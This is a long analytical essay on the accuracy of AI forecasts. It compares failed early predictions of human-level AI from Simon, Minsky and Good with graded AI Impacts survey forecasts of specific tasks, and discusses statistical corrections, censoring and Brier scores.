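The no-correction view goes too far if it treats a poor record as uninformative. Alexander himself defends AI forecasts because they contain more than zero information. In the 2022 survey, the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, and he thinks even this is informative. By the same standard, the old failed forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive also contain some information, although they are a small and unrepresentative set.

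One standard way to use a weak record is to apply only part of the correction it suggests. In a simple statistical model, the share to apply is

share = V ÷ (V + E)

Here V is the variance in bias that one would expect between groups of forecasters before looking at any record, and E is the variance of the error in using the old record to estimate today's bias, both on a logarithmic scale. E is large if there are few old forecasts or if today's forecasters may be quite different people. If E is three times V, the share is a quarter, and the old ratio of 4 becomes a correction factor of about 1.4. Applying this factor to the latest AI Impacts median lengthens the wait from 18 years to about 25, which gives a date around 2050. These numbers are illustrative, but the share would be exactly zero only if the old record were completely uninformative.

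A record of failure alone is still a weak argument, and even a prominent critic of AI seems to have thought so. In 1973 the Lighthill report, commissioned by the British government, gave a very negative assessment of the field's prospects. In a letter in The New York Review of Books, the writer, apparently Dreyfus, complained that Lighthill mostly inferred from past disappointments that further optimism was unjustified. Lighthill's one explanation was that the combinations a program has to consider multiply too quickly. The letter's author thought this left Lighthill open to the reply that better programs might soon reduce the number of combinations.

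Knowing why the old forecasts failed would help to set E. If forecasters failed because they mistook narrow successes for first steps toward human-level AI, as Mitchell believes, their record applies to anyone who does the same today. If they failed mainly because their computers were far too slow, their record may apply to almost no one today.

### Where the two views conflict

Someone who takes the different-targets view can still apply the old discount to today's forecasts of general AI, because Good and his contemporaries were forecasting the same thing and, on this view, test scores cannot cancel their errors. The no-correction view rules out that kind of adjustment, so anyone who holds it has to give up the discount. The two would therefore read the latest AI Impacts median very differently.

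| View | Multiply the 18-year wait by | Date | Effect of further early milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different targets, with the full old discount | 4 | 2096 | Little or none |
| No correction | 1 | 2042, with a wider range | None, unless forecasters change their own dates |
| Offset that exactly cancels | 1 | 2042 | Moves the date earlier |

Making no correction and treating the two records as exactly offsetting give the same forecast date today, but the dates will diverge as soon as AI passes another group of tests earlier than forecast. To keep the full discount, a reader must believe both that the two records concern different targets and that today's forecasters share the old bias.

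A critic can reject the offset for either reason but cannot switch between them. Some people may dismiss early milestones because they think AI forecasts are too unreliable to use, and then cite the failed forecasts of the 1960s as proof that today's predicted dates for human-level AI are too early. That treats one set of errors as noise and the other as a reliable bias, which is the one-sided use of uncertainty that Alexander warned against.

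## Forecasts of general AI dates: what has failed and what cannot yet be graded

The failed forecasts that critics cite come largely from I. J. Good and two of the first AI researchers, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser checked their original texts. In context, some of the forecasts are vaguer than the versions that circulate, and the most extreme one is probably not genuine.

### Dates from the founders of the field

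In 1960, in a passage about which jobs people would keep, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Taken alone, the sentence reads as a forecast of something like human-level AI by 1980. In the passage, Simon applied the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which machines take the tasks where their lead over people is greatest and people keep the rest. He expected people to keep doing some manual work, some problem solving and some service jobs that need face-to-face contact.

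Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting HLMI. The doubt is fair with respect to cost, because HLMI must do every job more cheaply than human workers. It does less to weaken Simon's claim about ability, since a machine may be able to do a job that a person still does more cheaply. No machine in 1980 could do all the work a person could, so the forecast failed even if it was only about ability.

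Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this impossible to refute, although he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. He was firmer in 1967, when he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 30 years, that forecast came due in 1997 and failed. Its target was lower than HLMI, though, which requires machines to do "every task", because "few compartments" allows some exceptions.

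Good gave the most dates, and he revised them over time. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not to exist before the end of the century. In 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10". His expected wait had grown from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970, so he had begun to correct himself before his first date arrived.

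The table gives the smallest waiting-time ratio that each forecast can have, given that general AI had not arrived by 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Forecast wait | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 20 years | 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 16 years | 4 |
| Good, 1965 | 2000 at the latest | 35 years at most | 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967 | about 1997 | about 30 years | 2 |
| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 24 years | 2.3 |

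Good's guess of 1978 is the worst of the five. The geometric mean of all five, which still counts Good three times, is about 2.5. Using it would move the latest AI Impacts median from 2042 to about 2070 instead of 2096.

An even worse forecast is attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as almost ready to roam the moon, though it could barely get down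 a straight corridor.

Minsky's own account of his views is not very reliable either. He recalled agreeing with the AI researcher John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. It is safest to leave the 1970 Life quotation out of Minsky's record. This matters because even the eight-year end of its range would now have a minimum ratio of 7. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online catalogue of predictions, still attributes the quotation to him without mentioning the denial.

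### The sceptics who named no year

Most early publications on AI gave no date for human-level machines. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about the matter, though he found a few who did. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". He was right, but he named no year, so lists of dated forecasts leave him out. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

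The record also has a long gap after the founders' forecasts. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was, and few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. AI boomed again commercially in the early 1980s, but on Muehlhauser's reading the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Researchers who searched for individual forecasts of human-level AI found only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power. The common picture of AI researchers promising general AI in every boom therefore fits the 1960s much better than the 1980s.

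### What the collections contain

Armstrong and Sotala drew their 95 dates from a database of 257 predictions about AI that other researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. To get one year from each, Armstrong took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median respondent's answer in a survey. If someone gave a date only for superintelligent AI or for something short of human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

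These rules can create differences that the forecasters did not intend. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that a forecast of AI "within about 100 years" may be given a date 50 years earlier than a forecast of AI "in about 100 years".

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet did not classify anyone as an expert. One of its eight columns on how people had arrived at their forecasts was headed "expert authority", which apparently covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. The label applied to 62 forecasts, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts, so an expert who gave reasons could be counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong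 and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the kind of work each person did.

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups seem to differ. Futurists and people working on general AI often expected it within 25 years, while other AI researchers did so about half as often. This weakens the idea that all AI forecasters share one bias, so it is important to know who made the failed forecasts before using them to correct a survey of mainstream researchers.

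There is little evidence for one popular explanation of the optimism, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In AI Impacts' version of the data, forecasters' ages were almost entirely uncorrelated with how many years away they predicted AI to be.

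AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results, statements that were not about general AI, and repeat forecasts that one person had made within ten years. (Under the last rule, at most two of Good's four forecasts between 1959 and 1970 would count.) Muehlhauser sorted the 65 and found that three groups supplied about 70% of them:

- the earliest AI scientists, before 1971: 5 forecasts
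- a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s: 18
- people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012: 23

Muehlhauser gives the remainder as 29, but it must be 19 if the total is 65. The selection of forecasts probably reflects who searched for them. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assembled the original database, one of the institute's founders belonged to the futurist circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with other contacts, such as in machine learning, would have found rather different forecasts.

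People who announce dates in public also tend to predict earlier ones than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. About half of the surveys gave later dates and the others gave roughly the same dates, for an overall difference of around a decade. Public forecasts will therefore tend to fail sooner than survey forecasts from the same profession.

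### The survey of 1972

The best evidence of what a wider group of early researchers believed is a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, which Donald Michie published in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The 67 respondents worked in or close to machine intelligence, and one question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed adult human-level intelligence.

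| Answer | Share of respondents | Latest date it allows | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 | Too early |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 | Too early |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None | Not refuted |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Events have not refuted the last group. Read as a judgement about 2022, their answer was correct, because they thought human-level AI would not exist by then and it did not. An answer like this does not fit in a list of failed predictions, since it names no year by which AI will arrive.

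The share of forecasts that have failed has depended heavily on when they were checked. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers were still unrefuted in January 2015. Eight years later only about two fifths were, because the 50-year deadline had passed.

The middle respondent belongs to the 20-to-50-year group. If that answer means 50 years, the minimum ratio is 54 ÷ 50, or about 1.1, and applying it to the latest AI Impacts median moves 2042 only to 2043. But Grace thinks the poll offered just five options, so some people who meant 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If the middle respondent meant 35 years, the ratio would be about 1.5 and the date around 2052. Either correction is far smaller than one based on Good's 1978. The forecasts compared here are also more alike, since both polls asked groups of researchers.

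Michie wrote little about the poll's method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he may not have run the poll himself. Respondents apparently gave no confidence levels. Michie treated the answers as no more than opinion and wrote that forecasters of machine intelligence had no objective basis for their predictions.

Michie's article suggests why people in the field had become cautious by 1972. He thought researchers were close to building primitive but complete "working models" of an intelligent system, but he declined to say how long it would take to bring them near human level. He had learned from robotics how hard ordinary tasks were. He considered a walk to the tobacconist and back much harder for a machine than guiding a spacecraft to the moon and back, because equations can describe the spacecraft's world, whereas anything may turn up on the way to the shop. In *Forecasting and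 assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) were also cautious, describing machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

The researchers who answered the poll count for very little in the popular record. Grace counted 63 answers to the poll's question, compared with 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI database. But under Armstrong's rules a whole survey is recorded as a single date, and AI Impacts left surveys out of its edited collection.

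### Why every graded date is too early

Because general AI has not arrived, the only forecasts we can grade are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were too early. We cannot yet identify the forecasts that will prove too late. This censoring can make even an unbiased group of forecasters look far too optimistic.

Suppose that several decades ago 100 people gave dates for general AI, and that it will arrive in 2040. Their dates follow a normal distribution centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 20 years, so as a group they are unbiased. The year 2026 is 14 years, or 0.7 standard deviations, before the true date, so about 24 of the 100 dates would already have passed.

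| Year of grading | Shown too early | Shown too late | Not yet gradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| 2010 | 7 | 0 | 93 |
| 2020 | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| 2026 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| 2040, once AI has arrived | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In 2026 a critic could truthfully say that all 24 forecasts that had come due were too early. Their average date was about 2014, 26 years before the true one. But if the critic corrected for this by adding 26 years to everyone's date, that would introduce a large bias into a full set of forecasts that had none.

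A biased group could produce the same record. If the same 100 people gave the same dates but general AI did not arrive until 2080, their average date would be 40 years too early. The record in 2026 would still show 24 failures and 76 open forecasts. Censoring explains how an unbiased group could have produced such a record, but it is not evidence that the forecasters were unbiased.

Open forecasts also have minimum ratios, but these are low. A forecast made in 2011 for 2041 currently has a minimum of 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5, so we know only that the wait will be at least half as long as forecast. No forecast has a maximum ratio until general AI arrives, so the record limits how pessimistic a forecast could have been but not how optimistic.

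Most forecasts in the collection cannot yet be graded. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala counted only 15 failures among their 95 dates. The median date in the edited collection falls between 2030 and 2037, depending on how one interprets the statements.

Lists of failed forecasts add a second filter. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes only forecasts whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. Such a list can document particular errors, but it cannot show how often forecasters err, because it leaves out forecasts whose deadlines are still to come.

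### What censoring does not excuse

Once a forecast date has passed without the predicted result, we know the minimum size of the error. Simon predicted twenty years, and the actual time will be at least 66, so he was off by at least 46 years. Forecasts that are still open would not reduce that error even if they proved correct.

All six public forecasts from before 1980 in the edited collection had come due by 2010. Censoring does not help that group either, because it has no later dates still pending to balance the early ones. Anyone defending the founders has to argue that the list is unrepresentative, and Shannon's absence from it supports that argument.

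However, the number of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six forecasts were about the same event. If general AI proved harder than anyone could have known, they would all have failed together. If each forecast had an even chance of being too early, all six would be too early only once in 64 times, but that calculation assumes their errors were unrelated.

The confidence of the failed forecasts matters more than their number. When Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000, he left open an almost 50% chance that it would not arrive by then. His 1970 forecast of 1994 ± 10 left much less room for a late arrival. He did not define the ±10, but if he meant one standard deviation of a bell curve, his forecast implied a chance of under one in a thousand that the machine would arrive after 2026. Events have refuted that forecast about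 as thoroughly as they can refute any probabilistic forecast.

Respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. That period ended in 2025 without HLMI, an outcome to which they had given a 90% chance, so this does not count as a failed prediction.

### General dates that have come due since

The dates in several later forecasts have also passed. Boys Who Cried AI lists Moravec's 1988 prediction that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, and the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 claim that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. It also includes a 2001 guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

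Vinge's minimum ratio is 1.1 and Moravec's is 1.7, both better than most of the founders' figures. These ratios don't show that forecasters have improved, because a date that expired recently always has a minimum ratio close to 1, and the ratio will keep rising until general AI appears.

Compilers have collected forecasts made since 2015 that predicted general AI by the end of 2026 or earlier. All but one came from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI. The exception is a 2016 statement by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook.

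| Speaker and year | Wording | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2016 | A goal of getting "better than human level at all of the primary human senses" in five to ten years | 2021 to 2026 |
| Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years from now" | 2025 |
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." | End of 2025 |
| Musk, May 2024 | Asked how long until AGI: "Next year." | End of 2025 |
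| Musk, 2025 | On digital superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." | End of 2026 |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI "smarter than any one human probably by the end of this year" | End of 2026 |

The first three quotations come from Boys Who Cried AI, whose handling of the Life article is a reason for some caution. The May 2024 exchange comes from Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), the one about superintelligence from *2025 in AI predictions*, and the last from Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026).

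Zuckerberg's statement is hard to grade because he was describing a goal, as Keenable points out, and because his list of "senses" included vision, hearing, language and "general cognition". The anonymous cataloguer accepts that AI has matched or beaten people on narrow tests of these abilities, but marks the statement as a whole as missed because general cognition is still an open question.

Musk's forecasts for 2025 are easier to grade if one accepts his own judgement. In January 2026 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of that year, which implied that it was not yet. Readers who think current systems already count as AGI would grade his "next year" as a hit, or close to one. The two forecasts for 2026 have less than three months left. The superintelligence forecast is the riskier one, because he defined the term as being smarter than any human at anything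 and added "for sure".

The Musk entries are good evidence against trusting his short deadlines, but they are little help in judging anyone else's. Under AI Impacts' ten-year rule, they would count as a single forecast. None of them resembles a survey median that falls 18 years after the survey.

Some statements about 2026 do not belong on the list. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025). That is the earliest date he considered possible, so he will not be wrong if 2026 ends without AGI, just as the survey respondents were not wrong when 2025 did. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote in 2025 that one or more companies would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 to have created AGI. His prediction would be correct if a company made that claim, even if the claim were false.

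## Forecasts of specific tasks, from 1957 to 2026

The argument that early milestones offset the failed forecasts of human-level AI depends on forecasters having been too pessimistic about specific tasks. Some recent forecasts were too pessimistic, but the best-known early ones were too optimistic, and the AI Impacts surveys contain errors in both directions.

### Simon's forecasts of 1957

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contains four predictions for the next ten years, which the blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes along with much of the argument around them:

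1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

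Only the chess forecast has a clear date of success. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, so the wait was 40 years instead of ten, a waiting-time ratio of 4. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon noted that he was off by a factor of four. The ratio for I. J. Good's guess of 1978 is also 4 so far, but it will keep rising.

The other three forecasts are hard to grade because their wording leaves so much to judgment. In the same talk, Simon said that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting. Read generously, the music forecast had nearly come true before he made it, but a strict grader would have to decide how many critics must agree and how much value is "considerable". Grading the theorem forecast likewise requires deciding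 what counts as "important". Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon as saying that he regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, so he would readily have counted them toward the psychology forecast. That forecast also accepts statements about programs.

Simon defended his predictions in 1998, when the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask where the one about chess had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right that computers would play championship chess, so his prediction was useful to anyone who only wanted to know whether that was possible, but it would have badly misled anyone planning for 1967.

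Herbert Simon had little evidence for his forecasts in 1957, as he told his audience. Very few programs yet solved problems by rules of thumb, and the chess programs he mentioned played only rudimentary chess. Early hopes for machine translation, which Dreyfus criticised in 1965, were based on similarly limited work and also proved premature.

Some people at the time were more careful. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that really good machine translation might take some time and significant innovation. Shannon also thought that technology forecasts are usually far too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. Writers now use much the same explanation for forecasts that underestimated progress, but Shannon offered it when the most conspicuous forecasts about AI tasks were failing because they overestimated it.

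Early forecasts of specific tasks therefore tended to be too optimistic, like early forecasts of human-level AI, though very few of them can be graded. This is some evidence against the idea that people are naturally too hopeful about general AI and too cautious about specific tasks. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the same people were too hopeful about both.

### How the surveys ask about tasks

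AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers for forecasts on the same 32 tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with small changes to the wording, and added seven more tasks in 2023. The tasks range from sorting long lists of numbers to writing a novel good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. Each respondent was asked about only four tasks, so each task drew about 250 estimates.

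The surveys ask when a task will be feasible, meaning that a top lab could get AI to do it within a year if it wanted to. This definition suits a question about what AI can do, but it makes the forecasts hard to grade. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab has tried. Graders who look for demonstrations will therefore tend to date milestones too late and judge too many forecasts too optimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which a different group asked researchers when milestones would be "achieved and made public". That is easier to check, but respondents must also guess what labs will want to do.

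The form of the question also changes the answer. As with HLMI, half the respondents are asked for a number of years and half for a probability. In 2016, those asked for years gave AI an even chance of producing a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years. Those asked for probabilities gave it only a 27.5% chance over the same period. Grace and colleagues found that asking for probabilities systematically produces later forecasts, and in 2023 it doubled the forecast wait for HLMI from 17 years to 34. They do not know which form is more accurate.

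A factor of two is as large as many of the biases that people hope to measure with these surveys. If AI does a task after ten years, a forecast of ten years has a ratio of 1 and a forecast of 20 years has a ratio of 0.5. A grader could find the group accurate or pessimistic depending on which half of the answers he used.

### Grading the 2016 list

Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He used only the answers given in years. Because the definition of "feasible" gives a lab up to a year to do the work, he took the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and checked whether AI had publicly done each task by one year later.

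He judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of seven to 15 because many of the calls were subjective. The respondents' probabilities implied that AI would have done somewhere between six and 17, and his best estimate was about nine. That is very close, but a forecaster can get the total right and the tasks wrong. Levermore therefore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of error for forecasts given as probabilities:

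Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if AI did the task and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast adds a squared error of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Levermore then recalculated the score as if respondents had given longer or shorter waits for every task.

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
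|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

All the changes made the forecasts worse. Since shortening every wait did not help, respondents were probably not too pessimistic across the board. The poor score for shuffled dates suggests that they also had some idea of which tasks were easier.

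These differences are fragile, however. Levermore rounded probabilities down to the nearest figure respondents had given, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten counted as 10% throughout the years between. He thought this made the forecasts look worse than they were. He also later concluded that the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft released just after his cut-off date, could write a good high-school history essay. Counting the essay would have raised the number of completed tasks to 11 and the score to 0.24, as large a change as making every wait 1.2 times shorter. The respondents would still have beaten both of the 1.5-times alternatives, which would each have scored 0.29.

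Alexander graded the same list in 2023 and ended up with Levermore's ten completed tasks plus the essay. They had started further apart, and much of their disagreement was about wording. Alexander had planned to mark speech transcription as undone because AI could not match the best human transcribers, but the survey requires only the level of a typical human. Levermore had counted the strategy game StarCraft as done, but he changed his mind because DeepMind's AlphaStar program had beaten 99.8% of players without reliably beating the very best. He also accepted that AI could explain a computer's moves in a game after ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves to him. Those two changes moved the respondents' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

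The programming tasks caused a more basic dispute. The survey describes a system that writes sorting code "given only" a specification and some examples. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought language models should not count, since they had seen plenty of sorting code in training. Levermore read the phrase as describing what the system receives when it does the task, not its earlier training. Both readings are reasonable, and the 2016 respondents may also have split between them.

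### Tasks that were due and tasks that were not

Alexander counted six errors in each direction among the 2016 respondents' forecasts. By the dates in his table, they were too optimistic about seven or eight tasks, depending on whether half a year counts, but the errors still roughly balance. This balance seems to add to the evidence that the respondents had no bias, but it is less reassuring when the tasks are sorted by the dates they gave.

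| Median date given in 2016 | Number of tasks | Done early | Done on time or up to a year late | Not done when graded in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2024 or later | 21 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

If the median forecasts were unbiased, about half of the 11 tasks with medians of 2023 or earlier should have been done early, but none were. The forecasts were too pessimistic for six tasks, which were done early, and all six had a median of 2026. In 2023, a task with that median could be early or still open, but it could not yet be late.

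This does not prove that the respondents were too optimistic. When people guess dates for 32 tasks, the ones they expect soonest will tend to be those whose difficulty they underestimated most. Some of the undone tasks may also have been feasible. Levermore thought that AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds mainly because no lab had seriously tried. His rough guess was a 40–50% chance that, if top labs had tried a year earlier, AI would by then have done two tasks from a group of four that included Angry Birds and laundry folding.

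The type of task seems to matter more than any general tendency for forecasts to be too early or too late. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Five of the six tasks achieved early involved language or code, and the sixth was making a realistic video of a scene from a new angle. The overdue tasks included three video games and folding laundry.

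The 2016 list does little to offset the misses of the old general forecasts. For the 16 tasks that AI had done or that were overdue, the waiting-time ratios in Alexander's table have a geometric mean of at least 0.93, very close to an exact hit. To cancel a ratio of 4 from the old general forecasts, a reader would have to give the 2016 list at least 95% of the weight. A strong offset would have to come from later forecasts.

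### The 2022 list

AI improved a lot between 2016 and 2022, but the survey forecasts mostly moved later. Alexander's comparison of the two rounds shows later medians for 27 of the 32 tasks and earlier ones for five. The typical date moved back three years. Most of the 2022 respondents had not taken part before, so few individuals had changed their minds, but researchers in the same field were now giving later dates, which made it more likely that AI would reach the milestones early.

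He found that AI had achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 median forecasts and was late on none. Six of the nine show how much worse the later survey made the respondents' record.

| Task | Year AI did it | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker's World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple sorting code in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
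| Explain a computer's moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had already done the first three tasks in the table when the survey went out, but AI Impacts kept them so that the list would match the 2016 version. The 2027 estimate for the poker win was therefore wrong about what AI could already do. The mistake is perhaps understandable, since a respondent who sees a finished task on a list of future achievements may suspect that the question refers to something harder. Alexander checked this explanation against the five tasks that ChatGPT did a few months after the survey. AI had not yet done those tasks when people answered, so the explanation could not apply to them, yet the estimates were just as far off.

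His two tables disagree on two tasks. The table for 2016 dates AI's ability to make a video of a scene from a new angle to 2021 and its ability to transcribe speech as well as a person to 2022, but the table for 2022 marks both tasks as undone. If the dates in the 2016 table are right, the number of tasks achieved early rises from nine to 11.

No tasks came late, but that means very little because none of the 2022 median dates had passed when he graded them. How early the tasks came is a better test. Eight of the nine arrived before the year by which respondents had given them a 10% chance.

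Early grading cannot explain that result. If forecasters are well calibrated, about one task in ten will eventually arrive before its 10% year, or about three on a list of 32. Someone who grades the list after only a year should find fewer, because others could still qualify later. If the tasks are independent, eight or more would arrive before their 10% years only about 1% of the time, even if the grader waited until all those years had passed.

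The 1% figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence. Excluding the three tasks that AI had already done, AI did at least five of the remaining 29 before their 10% years. Again assuming independence, five or more would eventually be done that early about 16% of the time, though this should happen far less often within a year of the survey. The tasks were also not independent, because one product accounted for five of them. The respondents had badly underestimated large language models, but the eight or nine early tasks are not separate pieces of evidence about how people forecast AI.

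### The lists in 2026

Ten years after the first survey, several of its tasks test the forecasts in different ways.

| Task | What AI has to do | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best human players | 2020 | 2024 |
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | mid-2021 | 2027 |
| 5 km race | Beat the fastest human runners through city streets in a two-legged robot body | 2026 | 2032 |
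| Putnam competition | Match the best entrants in a very hard mathematics contest for students | 2051 | 2027 |
| Publishable theorems | Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 |

The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about Angry Birds and folding laundry, unless the tasks were feasible but nobody had demonstrated it. Alexander found both tasks still undone in 2023, after their median forecast dates had passed, and later successes cannot change that. His table describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", a higher bar than the survey's, which a robot could meet by matching an ordinary shop worker.

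The 2016 median forecast was that a robot would beat the fastest runners in a 5 km race by this year. That forecast will have been too early if no robot can do so by the end of December, and right or too late otherwise. The 2022 respondents said 2032, which could turn out to be too late.

The 2016 Putnam forecast was probably much too pessimistic. Respondents gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best entrants within 15 years, so they thought even a success in 2030 was unlikely. The 94% that Todd reports for FrontierMath is strong indirect evidence of this, though Putnam entrants must write out proofs and FrontierMath mostly checks final answers. If AI reaches the Putnam standard by the end of 2026, the waiting-time ratio will be below 0.3.

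The forecast for proving theorems is harder to judge because AI has to choose what to prove, work autonomously and succeed routinely. A single famous proof or a high test score would not be enough. In 2016 the respondents gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. If AI meets this description today, the forecast was too pessimistic by one of the largest margins on the list.

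Half of the 2016 respondents answered with probabilities, and some of those answers can now be checked too. They estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Because the date was fixed, someone can now grade all 32 tasks at once, including those AI has not done, without waiting for each median to pass, which Levermore could not do in 2023.

It is still much too early to grade the 2022 list in full. Of the 23 tasks that Alexander marked as undone, only Angry Birds and StarCraft had median forecasts before 2026, and 13 have a median of 2027. That makes 2027 the first real test of whether the respondents were too optimistic. The tasks due that year include several from robotics and games, where the 2016 respondents expected success too soon.

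The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing all but six of their 39 tasks within ten years. By 2028, they expected AI to be able to build a working payment website from scratch and to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further to improve its score) without human help. They thought the following tasks would take longest:

| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2023 |
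|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 |

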